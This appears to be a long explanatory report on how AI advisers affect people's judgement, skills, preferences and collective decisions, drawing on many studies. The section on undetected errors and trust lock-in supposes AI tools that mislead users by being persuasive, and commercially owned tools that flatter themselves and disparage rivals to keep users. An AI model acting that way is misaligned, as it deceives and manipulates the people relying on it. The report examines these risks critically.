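A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment with 404 people and an older generation of AI. Phrases like the one in the title made participants less likely to agree with the AI's answers to medical questions, and made their own answers more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving accuracy.

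A hedge helps only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Under the quiz rule, a user who copies everything scores 40. Suppose instead that the AI hedges on 40 of its answers, and the user says "I don't know" to those. If the hedges cover 25 of the 30 mistakes and 15 of the right answers, she copies 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones and scores 50. If the hedges fall at random, she copies 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones and scores 24, so the hedging makes her more cautious but lowers her score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

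An AI can go further and decline to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that always gave advice. Others were told that their AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and it showed "No advice available" on two of the decisions.

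The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, the switching rate was 38.2 percent with the AI that always advised and 53.3 percent with the AI that sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4 percent and 68.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

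All the advice was sound, so the confident users were right to accept more of it. Wolczynski and colleagues think they did so because the AI's silences spared them the effort of repeatedly weighing its view against their own. Another possible reason is that the AI that always advised may have annoyed people on two decisions by telling them to choose a different good option even if they had already chosen well. The silences were random, so the experiment shows how people react to silence but not whether silence can protect them from bad advice.

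### Asking for the user's view first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this, but in the film experiments it would at least have recorded any "I don't know" before a fluent suggestion replaced it.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent at first, 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past, so they might have done much better by copying it. Answering first may help people hold on to their own views, including mistaken ones.

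*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that, in one-off decisions, designs that made people commit to an answer first or held back information reduced excessive reliance more dependably than explanations did. It also describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to make them think harder all failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The designs worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

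Users often dislike the extra work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that such designs have benefits but often reduce usability and satisfaction. A bank could reasonably ask for a customer's own view before she moves her pension, but if it asked before every small payment, she would probably learn to type anything to get past the question.

### Questions or evidence in place of answers

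Users cannot copy an AI's answer if it withholds one. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a classroom assistant that asks students for evidence and raises counter-arguments but will not make the decision for them. There is still little evidence on how such tools affect accuracy, but forecasters who used Ming's "Socratic" model showed no clear gain and disliked it.

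A more promising method is to have people answer smaller parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 problems on which an AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on problems the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. There was no such gap when people answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers.

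The AI can also supply evidence and leave the verdict to the user. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked whether AI-generated sentences were true. People who saw only search results and selected evidence avoided relying too much on the AI, but those who also saw its verdict and confidence score relied on it too much. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot's facts seemed to help people more than its questions, and it makes supplying evidence without a verdict the most attractive of these repairs.

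Reading evidence takes time, but many people already do some of it. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways to check an answer were looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common. One interviewee said she would probably not read a source if she was in a rush. Interviewees preferred short excerpts from the sources to bare links because excerpts made checking easier.

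## Dependence on the judgement and preferences of machines

An excerpt from a source helps people check an AI's answer only if they still know what to look for. Suppose the nurse with the mortgage uses a briefing tool for every financial decision for ten years. She may forget how to draw up a budget because she never has to. Even if she can still budget, she may be unable to tell when the tool is wrong, because it answers questions she has no other way to settle. She may also come to want as much safety as the tool usually recommends, even if she keeps all her skills and checks every figure.

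People who rely on AI advice can regain a lost skill through practice, but practice won't help them judge a forecast that nobody can verify. If their own preferences have changed, they won't discover it by checking the AI's facts. Skill loss is the easiest of these problems to measure, because researchers can let people use AI and then test them without it.

### After the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group solved them alone. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. The second experiment used fractions again, and the third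 used reading comprehension. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, where weak participants could pass by copying. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

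Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the people with AI had more likely missed some practice or lost the will to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slow to someone who has just been getting answers in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they can do, but they did not test either explanation. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted even an hour.

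Longer studies have found larger losses. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand high school students had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used a version like ordinary ChatGPT raised their practice grades by 48 percent, but when they lost access they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers raised practice grades by 127 percent and avoided most of the later harm.

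Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary school students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared the change in students' marks after starting to use AI with the change among students who never used it. After six months, AI users' homework scores were up 18 percent and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down 20 percent. Scores on the two entrance exams that decide which high school or college a student attends fell by 18 and 24 percent, but the full decline took about two years, so a study lasting a few weeks would have missed most of it.

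These students chose when to start using AI. If some started because they were losing interest in school, the estimated effect of AI includes a decline that would have happened anyway. The fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research, although averaging across subjects makes it look about twice as large as it would in a single subject. For students with five months of AI use, the penalty shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025.

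A study using a different method gives some support to the finding. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from an online mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent had answered correctly before, about 53 percent would do so now. The confidence interval for the fall in odds is wide, from 2 to 44 percent, and the researchers inferred AI use without observing it.

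There is less evidence about people who already have a skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

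### Why some people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a randomised experiment with 211 American undergraduates. Students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test straight afterwards, taken without AI, that half scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 percent. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests.

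Differences in how long students studied explain much of the disagreement. Both groups of undergraduates studied for almost the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. The Chinese students, however, could use AI to finish their homework early. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who completed their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

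What people ask for also matters. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, but the groups had performed similarly on the test beforehand. Only about six of the undergraduates had AI write their essays. They received much higher marks than the control group, but had no advantage when they worked alone a week later.

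Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes identified six that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. After following undergraduates for seven weeks, Akgun and Toker (2026) likewise concluded in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* that lasting gains depended on how the students' later practice with AI was structured.

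Designers who make advice effortless may encourage the kind of use that weakens people's skills. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when requests cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Employers might not notice such a loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of AI use in the wider economy show people using skills they already have, but provide much less evidence about whether they are forming new ones.

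These studies all tested schoolwork, puzzles, programming or medicine, so they are indirect evidence about prudence. The nurse can manage without working out mortgage payments by hand, as people manage without long division, but she would be worse off if she stopped noticing when a plan did not fit her life.

AI might strengthen that kind of judgement if it gave people practice. Ludwig and colleagues describe a trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, whose training included a simulator that put them in ambiguous situations and pointed out errors in their decisions. The training reduced their use of non-lethal force by 23 percent. A savings tool could similarly ask the nurse to guess how long her cash would last without work before showing her the answer.

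### Losing the ability to check

A person who never learns a subject cannot supervise an AI that works on it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code, but they did not finish significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged 50 percent, while the developers who had worked alone averaged 67 percent. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which a developer needs to do when an AI has written it.

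Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How developers used the AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
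| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 24 minutes | 86% |

Only 26 people had AI, so the groups are tiny, but the last row is encouraging. Those developers let the AI do the work and still learned, because they went back to understand what it had done. On average, they took less than five minutes longer than the developers who handed everything over.

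A more accurate tool can leave its users with more errors if they stop checking. Suppose a planning tool makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 plans and an attentive user catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. The developer then cuts the mistakes to 4, but the user is out of practice and catches only 1, so 3 get through. If the developer cut the mistakes to 1, the user would be better off than at the start even if she never checked. The danger is therefore greatest with tools that are accurate enough that people stop checking but not accurate enough to use unchecked. It is also greater when the remaining mistakes are serious.

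### Undetected errors and undeserved trust

Some advice would be hard to check even for a user who had kept all her skills. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will do more and more of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true, so that anyone with enough computing power could produce strong ones quickly. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right tools, and keeping those tools accurate on questions where accuracy is difficult to verify.

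Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers need a measure of success to train a tool. They can train a forecasting tool on what happened, but they have no such record for a tool that clarifies a philosophical question. They might instead reward explanations that people find helpful, and the tool could then score well by being persuasive. More training could raise its scores while taking it further from the truth. A second AI could judge the explanations, but its subtle errors might pass into the tools it helped to train.

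The nurse's briefing tool has to answer both kinds of question. Anyone can check its figure for her monthly payment, but it is much harder to score its answer on whether she will be glad of the flat in thirty years. A developer who trained the tool on users' ratings would reward advice that sounds wise today. Forethought presents epistemic misalignment as a risk to prepare for, but reports no measured case of it. The film experiments do show that people can feel well informed when an AI has misled them.

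Trust lock-in occurs when people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it because it is already widely trusted. Forethought describes two ways it could begin. Someone with an agenda might build a tool that only looks neutral, or a mediocre tool might arrive first, and its owner's commercial interests might lead it to praise itself and talk down its rivals. Suppose 10 percent of a tool's users consider switching each year and ask the tool for advice. If it persuades nine in ten of them to stay, about 90 percent of the original users will remain after ten years, even if a better tool has existed all along. If they instead consulted an independent ranking that persuaded half of them to leave, about 60 percent would remain.

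Forethought's main remedy for lock-in is open tools that outsiders can audit, with a record of how each one reached its conclusions, so that people can settle disputes about which to trust. It also wants organisations whose incentives match the public good to build the tools. Few such organisations can afford the computing power, so it suggests that the poorer ones concentrate on testing other people's tools and publishing the results. This looks like the most practical proposal, because testing costs less than building and gives richer developers a reason to improve their tools.

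Audits would be less effective against epistemic misalignment. An auditor can discover that a tool favours its owner's products, but she can't discover that its philosophical advice is subtly wrong without some way of knowing what is right. Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of the solution. It recommends studying how current tools fail and collecting data that will take years to gather, such as human judgements about what wise decisions look like.

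Forethought also recommends getting early tools into use where adoption is the main obstacle, which seems to risk lock-in. It replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first in any case, and that if cautious developers hold back, others may gain that advantage instead. This reply is fair only if users can easily leave the early tools. A briefing tool that let the nurse take her records to a competitor would be much safer to release early than one that did not.

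### When advice changes what people want

Suppose a woman can spend 10,000 on a long trip now or save it and have 15,000 in twenty years. She discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so the later sum is worth about 6,800 to her today, and she would take the trip. After a year of conversations with a patient AI adviser, her discount rate has fallen to 1 percent. The later sum is now worth about 12,300 to her, so she saves, and she tells the adviser's developer, when asked, that she is satisfied. If an impatient adviser had left her rate at 4 percent or raised it, she would have taken the trip and been just as satisfied.

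Her satisfaction can't show which adviser served her better, because each would have helped shape the standard she uses to judge. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore give both advisers top ratings. Still, if she regretted saving even by her new standard, that would count against the advice.

The same difficulty arises without machines. Ludwig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger. That is some evidence that they saved too little, but a 70-year-old who wishes she had taken fewer trips at 30 would enjoy the extra money now and has already had the trips.

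Nudging is a milder form of influence. It changes what people do by changing how a choice is arranged, for instance by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Its defenders say that workers remain free to opt out and that no arrangement is neutral. Ludwig and colleagues call this an incomplete answer to the charge of paternalism, because people may accept a default without thinking. The size of a pension also may not show what a worker gave up for it, such as time with her ageing parents, or whether she ran up credit card debt.

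The freedom to opt out of a default protects a worker who wants the same things as before. If advice has changed what she wants, she can still opt out but sees no reason to. Advice can therefore threaten autonomy more than a default does, even though it seems more respectful because it gives reasons.

Ludwig and colleagues would let an algorithm do much of the thinking needed to reach reflective equilibrium. They acknowledge a trade-off between saving people effort and preserving their agency. Someone who lets an algorithm do most of this thinking will also find it harder to notice that her preferences are drifting.

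### What experiments show about values and risk

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise their choice. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations. For example, if one recommendation had put 80 percent in shares and the other 30, the groups' final shareholdings would have differed by about 18 percentage points.

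The two groups' portfolios differed in risk, but the researchers detected no difference in expected return per unit of risk, so neither recommendation was better by that measure. Whoever wrote the recommendation had partly decided how much risk people would take, and no later result could show that their choice was right. The experiment did not separate people's underlying attitude to risk from their choices, so they may have followed the AI without changing that attitude.

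*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values more directly. The researchers gave 200 adults dilemmas from people seeking advice and asked them to write a reply, then fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Before one of the replies, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

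Because both groups received AI text, the result isolates the effect of conversation. It doesn't show that people moved towards the models' own values. A shift that fades is also much less worrying than one that lasts. Repeated conversations might renew the shift, or people might stop responding to them. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, talking with an AI had no detectable effect on how much people gave to charity. The evidence that AI advice permanently changes what people want is therefore weak, but the experiments so far have been too short to rule it out.

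### Parents, advertisers and approval on reflection

People also shape one another's wants. Parents teach children to save, friends make expensive hobbies look attractive, and advertisers spend money to make people want things. If outside influence alone discredited a preference, nobody would have any preferences worth respecting. Years of holiday advertising may have influenced the woman's original discount rate of 4 percent, so protecting that rate from all change would not obviously respect her more than letting it change.

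This reply shows that not all influence is wrong, but some kinds may still be objectionable. A parent usually cares about the child and will see how things turn out, and the child also hears from teachers and friends who disagree. Viewers know that an advertiser wants to sell them something. An AI adviser can look neutral while serving its owner, and it can fit its arguments to what a user has told it in private. A single developer's setting can also push millions of people in the same direction. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not necessarily help, as the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues showed.

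People may also approve of a change after thinking about it. The woman might say that she used to be short-sighted and is glad to have learned patience. Such approval is better evidence than satisfaction, especially if she knows how the adviser influenced her and whose interests it served. But she judges the change by the wants she has now, possibly with the same adviser's help.

A trial could test how much weight such approval deserves. Researchers could randomly assign people a patient or an impatient adviser for a year, then tell everyone what had happened and let them reconsider with an adviser they had never used. If each group still approved of its own change, approval would be weak evidence of which change was good. If both groups settled on similar views, reflection would have corrected some of the influence, and their approval would deserve more weight.

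### Who chooses how cautious an adviser is

Buchanan and Foster argue that the economic question about language models is now whose preferences they impose. A person who hands decisions to an AI can't say in advance what she would want in every case, so the model's default preferences apply where she gave no instructions. Developers can set those defaults by fine-tuning, but some existing differences between models may be unintended results of training.

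Developers who chose how cautious their AI's advice should be would have their own interests in the choice. A fund manager that charges 1 percent of a client's assets each year earns more when she saves more and spends less in retirement, while a lender earns more when she borrows. The maker of a general chatbot may worry most about complaints. People are more likely to complain about money they lost than about returns they missed, so such a company would probably favour caution, whether or not it suited users.

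Users seem to be the right people to decide which preferences an AI adviser should follow, since it is their money. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared AI advisers that matched people's values in the decision they recommended, in their reasoning or in both. When participants moved from reading advice to choosing an adviser for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards advisers that recommended decisions in line with their values. A competitive market might therefore protect people from a machine's preferences by offering advisers that follow their own. It would also preserve their present bias, because someone who wants to spend today could choose an adviser that recommends it.

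Regulators could forbid the worst conflicts of interest, but they are not neutral either. The public blames regulators for savings lost in a crash but rarely for trips people gave up in order to save, so officials would tend to favour caution. A government that wanted to spend less on state pensions might also want its citizens to save more than they would choose to.

Regulators can avoid choosing a discount rate for everyone by setting rules for how AI advisers present their advice. Shafiabady's March 2026 opinion piece, *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, suggests that governments encourage or require AI systems to state their assumptions and include counter-arguments. It also proposes audits for patterns of influence and clear records of how a system personalises its answers. The piece reports no trial of these rules, and people may ignore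 stated assumptions just as many ignore confidence scores.

An assumption is harder to ignore when the adviser turns it into a question about the decision. Take the homeowner, who can pay 10,000 now to prevent an average loss of 16,000 in five years. The two are equal when

10,000 × (1 + r)^5 = 16,000

which gives a discount rate r of about 9.9 percent a year. If she cares only about average losses, the adviser doesn't need to assume a rate. It can tell her that the barrier is worth buying if she would rather have 110 next year than 100 now, and let her answer.

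An adviser in regular use could ask several such questions before its first recommendation and save the answers. Fish and colleagues found that models reliably follow a stated interest rate, so the difficult part is learning the right one. The adviser could also use the saved answers as a baseline. If the homeowner's answers moved steadily towards the model's default over the next few years, the adviser could show her the change and ask whether anything in her life explained it. It would also have to ask about her debts, since they affect whether she should take the 100 now.

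## From better individual decisions to a more prudent society

An adviser that asked good questions might leave the homeowner more patient, better protected against floods and with more savings. The claim that AI advice could make societies more prudent depends on millions of changes like hers adding up. Their combined effect might be larger than expected, because one person's saving and schooling can benefit others. But when many people save more at once, they change the economy they are saving in, and everyone who follows the same advice shares its mistakes. Many of the largest risks also depend on decisions that households don't make.

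### Whether patience makes countries rich

The best international data on patience come from the 2012 Global Preference Survey. Interviewers gave each person five choices between a fixed sum today and a larger sum in a year, adjusting the later sum after each answer. They also asked people how willing they were to give up something now to gain more later. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences vary more within countries than between them, so an AI adviser with one default level of patience would suit many people badly in any country.

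Countries with more patient people tend to be much richer. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) found that average patience alone accounts for about 39 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per head. Countries with more patient people also have more schooling and more physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Risk aversion had no reliable link with income. If these correlations are any guide, countries do better when their people give the future more weight, but not when they are more cautious.

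The link is far weaker between people in the same country:

| Comparison | Income that goes with one standard deviation more patience |
|---|---|
| Between countries | 5.6 times as high |
| Between regions of the same country | 19% higher |
| Between people in the same country | 5% higher |

None of these figures shows what would happen if AI advice made people more patient. Wealth may cause patience, since someone who can't afford dinner has good reason to take money today. Where courts are weak, people may also doubt that a promised payment will arrive. Sunde and colleagues tested several such explanations, for example by telling people to assume no inflation and by repeating the analysis using only the patience of each country's richest fifth. The link between patience and wealth held in every test, but it shrank by more than half when they accounted for property rights and democracy.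 They do not claim to have ruled out every other explanation.

Part of the gap between the first and last rows probably comes from measurement error. Five answers measure one person's patience imprecisely, but the errors largely cancel out in a national average. Sunde and colleagues argue that the rest reflects how people affect one another. A patient woman gains from her own saving and education, and if she lives in a patient country, she also gains from the factories and skills that other people's patience made possible.

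Their economic model gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. When everyone in the model becomes more patient, income rises about twice as much as when only one person does. This gap is close to the one in the survey data only when the model also assumes that a better-educated population makes everyone more productive. The result is hopeful for AI advice, but the model assumes that patience causes saving and schooling, so it shows only that the pattern could have arisen this way.

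### When everyone saves more

One person's saving barely affects the interest rate, but if everyone in a country saves more, banks have more money to lend than firms want to borrow at the current rate, so the rate falls. Cheaper loans let firms buy more equipment, which can raise wages. But each saver earns less than her adviser promised. Someone who saves 10,000 a year for 40 years ends up with about 950,000 at 4 percent interest but only about 754,000 at 3 percent.

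Extra saving can do more harm if firms do not want to invest more. Suppose households earn 100 in total and save 10 percent, which firms borrow and spend on equipment. Total spending is 100, which pays everyone's income. If every household then decides to save 15 percent but firms still want to invest only 10, spending falls to 95. Incomes therefore fall to 95, and households cut their spending again. The decline stops when income reaches about 67, because 15 percent of that is 10. Households then save the same amount as before, out of a much smaller income.

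Economists call this the paradox of thrift. Real economies would not usually shrink so far, because central banks can cut interest rates to encourage investment, and governments can spend more. The danger is greatest in a deep recession, when interest rates may already be close to zero.

AI advice could make recessions worse or milder, depending on whether it encourages people to cut spending or use their savings. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had savings. If millions of people did that in a recession, shops would lose customers and more people would lose their jobs. If the AI told them to draw on their savings instead, their spending would support other people's incomes as well as their own standard of living.

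### How much a government should value the distant future

Patience can also affect public decisions directly, through the discount rate that a government uses. The town council's sea wall would cost money now and prevent damage over many decades, so its value depends heavily on this rate. Economists often start from the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. One version that allows for uncertain growth is

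r = δ + ημ − ½η²σ²

Here r is the discount rate. The first term, δ, is the rate at which society counts people's well-being for less just because it comes later. The second term reflects that an extra dollar is worth less to future people if they are richer. In that term, μ is the average growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year for a century, people will be about 7.4 times as rich. With η at 2, an extra dollar will be worth about one fifty-fifth as much to them as it is to people today.

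The third term is the social version of precautionary saving. In it, σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. If growth is lower than expected, future people will be poorer and an extra dollar will be worth more to them, so uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate and raises the value of protecting them.

Suppose η is 2, μ is 2 percent and σ is 3 percent. The value today of 1 million dollars of harm in 100 years is 1,000,000 × e^(−100r):

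| δ | Discount rate r | Value today of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.82% | $8,100 |
| 0.1% | 3.92% | $19,800 |

A wall that costs 12 million dollars and prevents 1 billion dollars of damage 100 years from now is a bad investment in the first row and a good one in the second. Forecasting cannot establish which row is right, because choosing δ is mainly an ethical judgement. Someone who thinks a person's date of birth should not matter might still set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit.

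Accounting for uncertainty about growth can matter much more than choosing a lower δ. In the table, uncertainty lowers the discount rate by only 0.18 percentage points, because the formula assumes that good and bad years occur at random and largely cancel out over a century. If growth were instead equally likely to be zero or 4 percent a year for the whole century, with no yearly variation, and δ were 0.1 percent, 1 million dollars of harm would count as about 453,000 dollars today, almost 23 times as much as before. The case without growth accounts for nearly all of that average, because the people harmed would be no richer than people are now. An AI adviser could therefore change the council's decision by asking how sure the council is of a century of growth, without advising it on how patient to be.

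An AI adviser that applied its own discount rate without saying so would be dangerous. At the 4.9 percent a year that Fish and colleagues inferred from GPT-5's choices, $1 million of harm a century from now counts as about $8,400 today. At the 11.3 percent they inferred for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it counts as $22. Those rates came from choices about small private payments over five years at most, and either model might evaluate a sea wall differently. But a busy official who asked whether the wall was worth building might never learn what rate the answer depended on.

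### When everyone makes the same mistake

People's mistakes do less damage when they are independent. If some households save too much and others too little, total saving may still be about right. But if everyone consults the same AI, they may all err in the same direction.

Suppose N people each estimate a risk, and their errors have a variance of σ² (here σ describes people's errors, not growth). If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the error of their average has a variance of

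σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors of 1,000 people are uncorrelated, averaging their judgments cuts the variance to a thousandth of σ², the variance of one person's error. With a correlation of only 0.2, the variance of the average is about 0.2σ², which is 200 times larger. Adding more people barely helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

Better individual advice can make a society's combined judgement worse. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a flood risk, and each person's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Now suppose they all consult an AI that halves each person's standard deviation to 5 points but creates a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. The standard deviation for the average rises to 2.2 points, about seven times as large as before.

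But people's errors are rarely independent, because people read the same news and repeat the same rumours. If the correlation between their errors was 0.1 before the AI arrived, their average had an error of 3.2 points, so the error of 2.2 points with the AI is an improvement. Whether shared advice harms a society depends on how much error people already shared and on how much the AI reduces each person's error.

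Experiments have not yet measured well whether AI advice leads people to make the same errors. The chatbot in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann brought people's choices closer together, to a similar degree whether or not a task required them to think about what others would do. But it also improved accuracy, so the choices may have converged because people made fewer individual mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that sharing an assistant made a crowd's combined forecast worse. In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, essays that people wrote with ChatGPT were much more alike, but this is weak evidence about shared errors in saving or insurance.

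*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others, while an AI trains on those beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of training settings reliably improves what people learn. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI leaves people worse informed about at least one subject. For instance, a general chatbot might give good information about rivers but lack what residents know about one embankment.

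A council can reduce the danger by consulting models from different developers and by treating ten answers from the same model as one opinion. Using different developers would help less if they trained their models on much the same text. Trust lock-in would make a shared error last longer, because people would keep returning to the tool that made it.

### Whether AI could wear away common knowledge

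A society could also lose the knowledge that good advice depends on. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) examine this danger with an economic model. To invest well, for example, a person needs general knowledge about shares and bonds and knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will need the money. When she studies investment, she learns about both, and some of what she learns spreads to others. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare fault and posts the solution online helps many strangers but gains little herself. People therefore learn less than would be best for everyone.

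In the model, an AI agent gives each person accurate advice about her own situation. Her decisions improve, and she sensibly studies less. She also contributes less to the common stock of knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world keeps changing. With some of the constants left out, the stock develops according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + Eₜ) + Σ²

Here X is how precise the community's general knowledge is, E is how much precision its members add in a period, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. If Σ² is 1 and X is 0.5, adding 0.5 each period keeps X at 0.5. If AI leads people to halve their effort, X falls to about 0.43 in the next period and eventually to 0.39. In the full model, X falls further because people also have less reason to learn. General knowledge makes a person's own learning more useful, so that incentive weakens as general knowledge declines.

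The decline can reinforce itself until no general knowledge remains. A community can get stuck at that point if people's effort is very sensitive to the reward for learning, falling by more than 4 percent for every 1 percent fall in the reward. The community then keeps its knowledge only if it starts with enough, and once the AI is sufficiently accurate, it loses all its knowledge however much it had at first. Where effort is less sensitive, as in professions with compulsory training, knowledge shrinks but the community does not get stuck with none. In both cases, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

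Several assumptions make this result more likely in the model. Knowledge of one's own situation is worthless in the model without general knowledge. In the basic version, the AI also contributes no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension that relaxes this assumption, AI-generated knowledge prevents a total loss, but the same forces remain as long as it can't fully replace what people discover. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model lives through a single period and then disappears. Real generations overlap, so older people can pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including this overlap would change the central results about stability.

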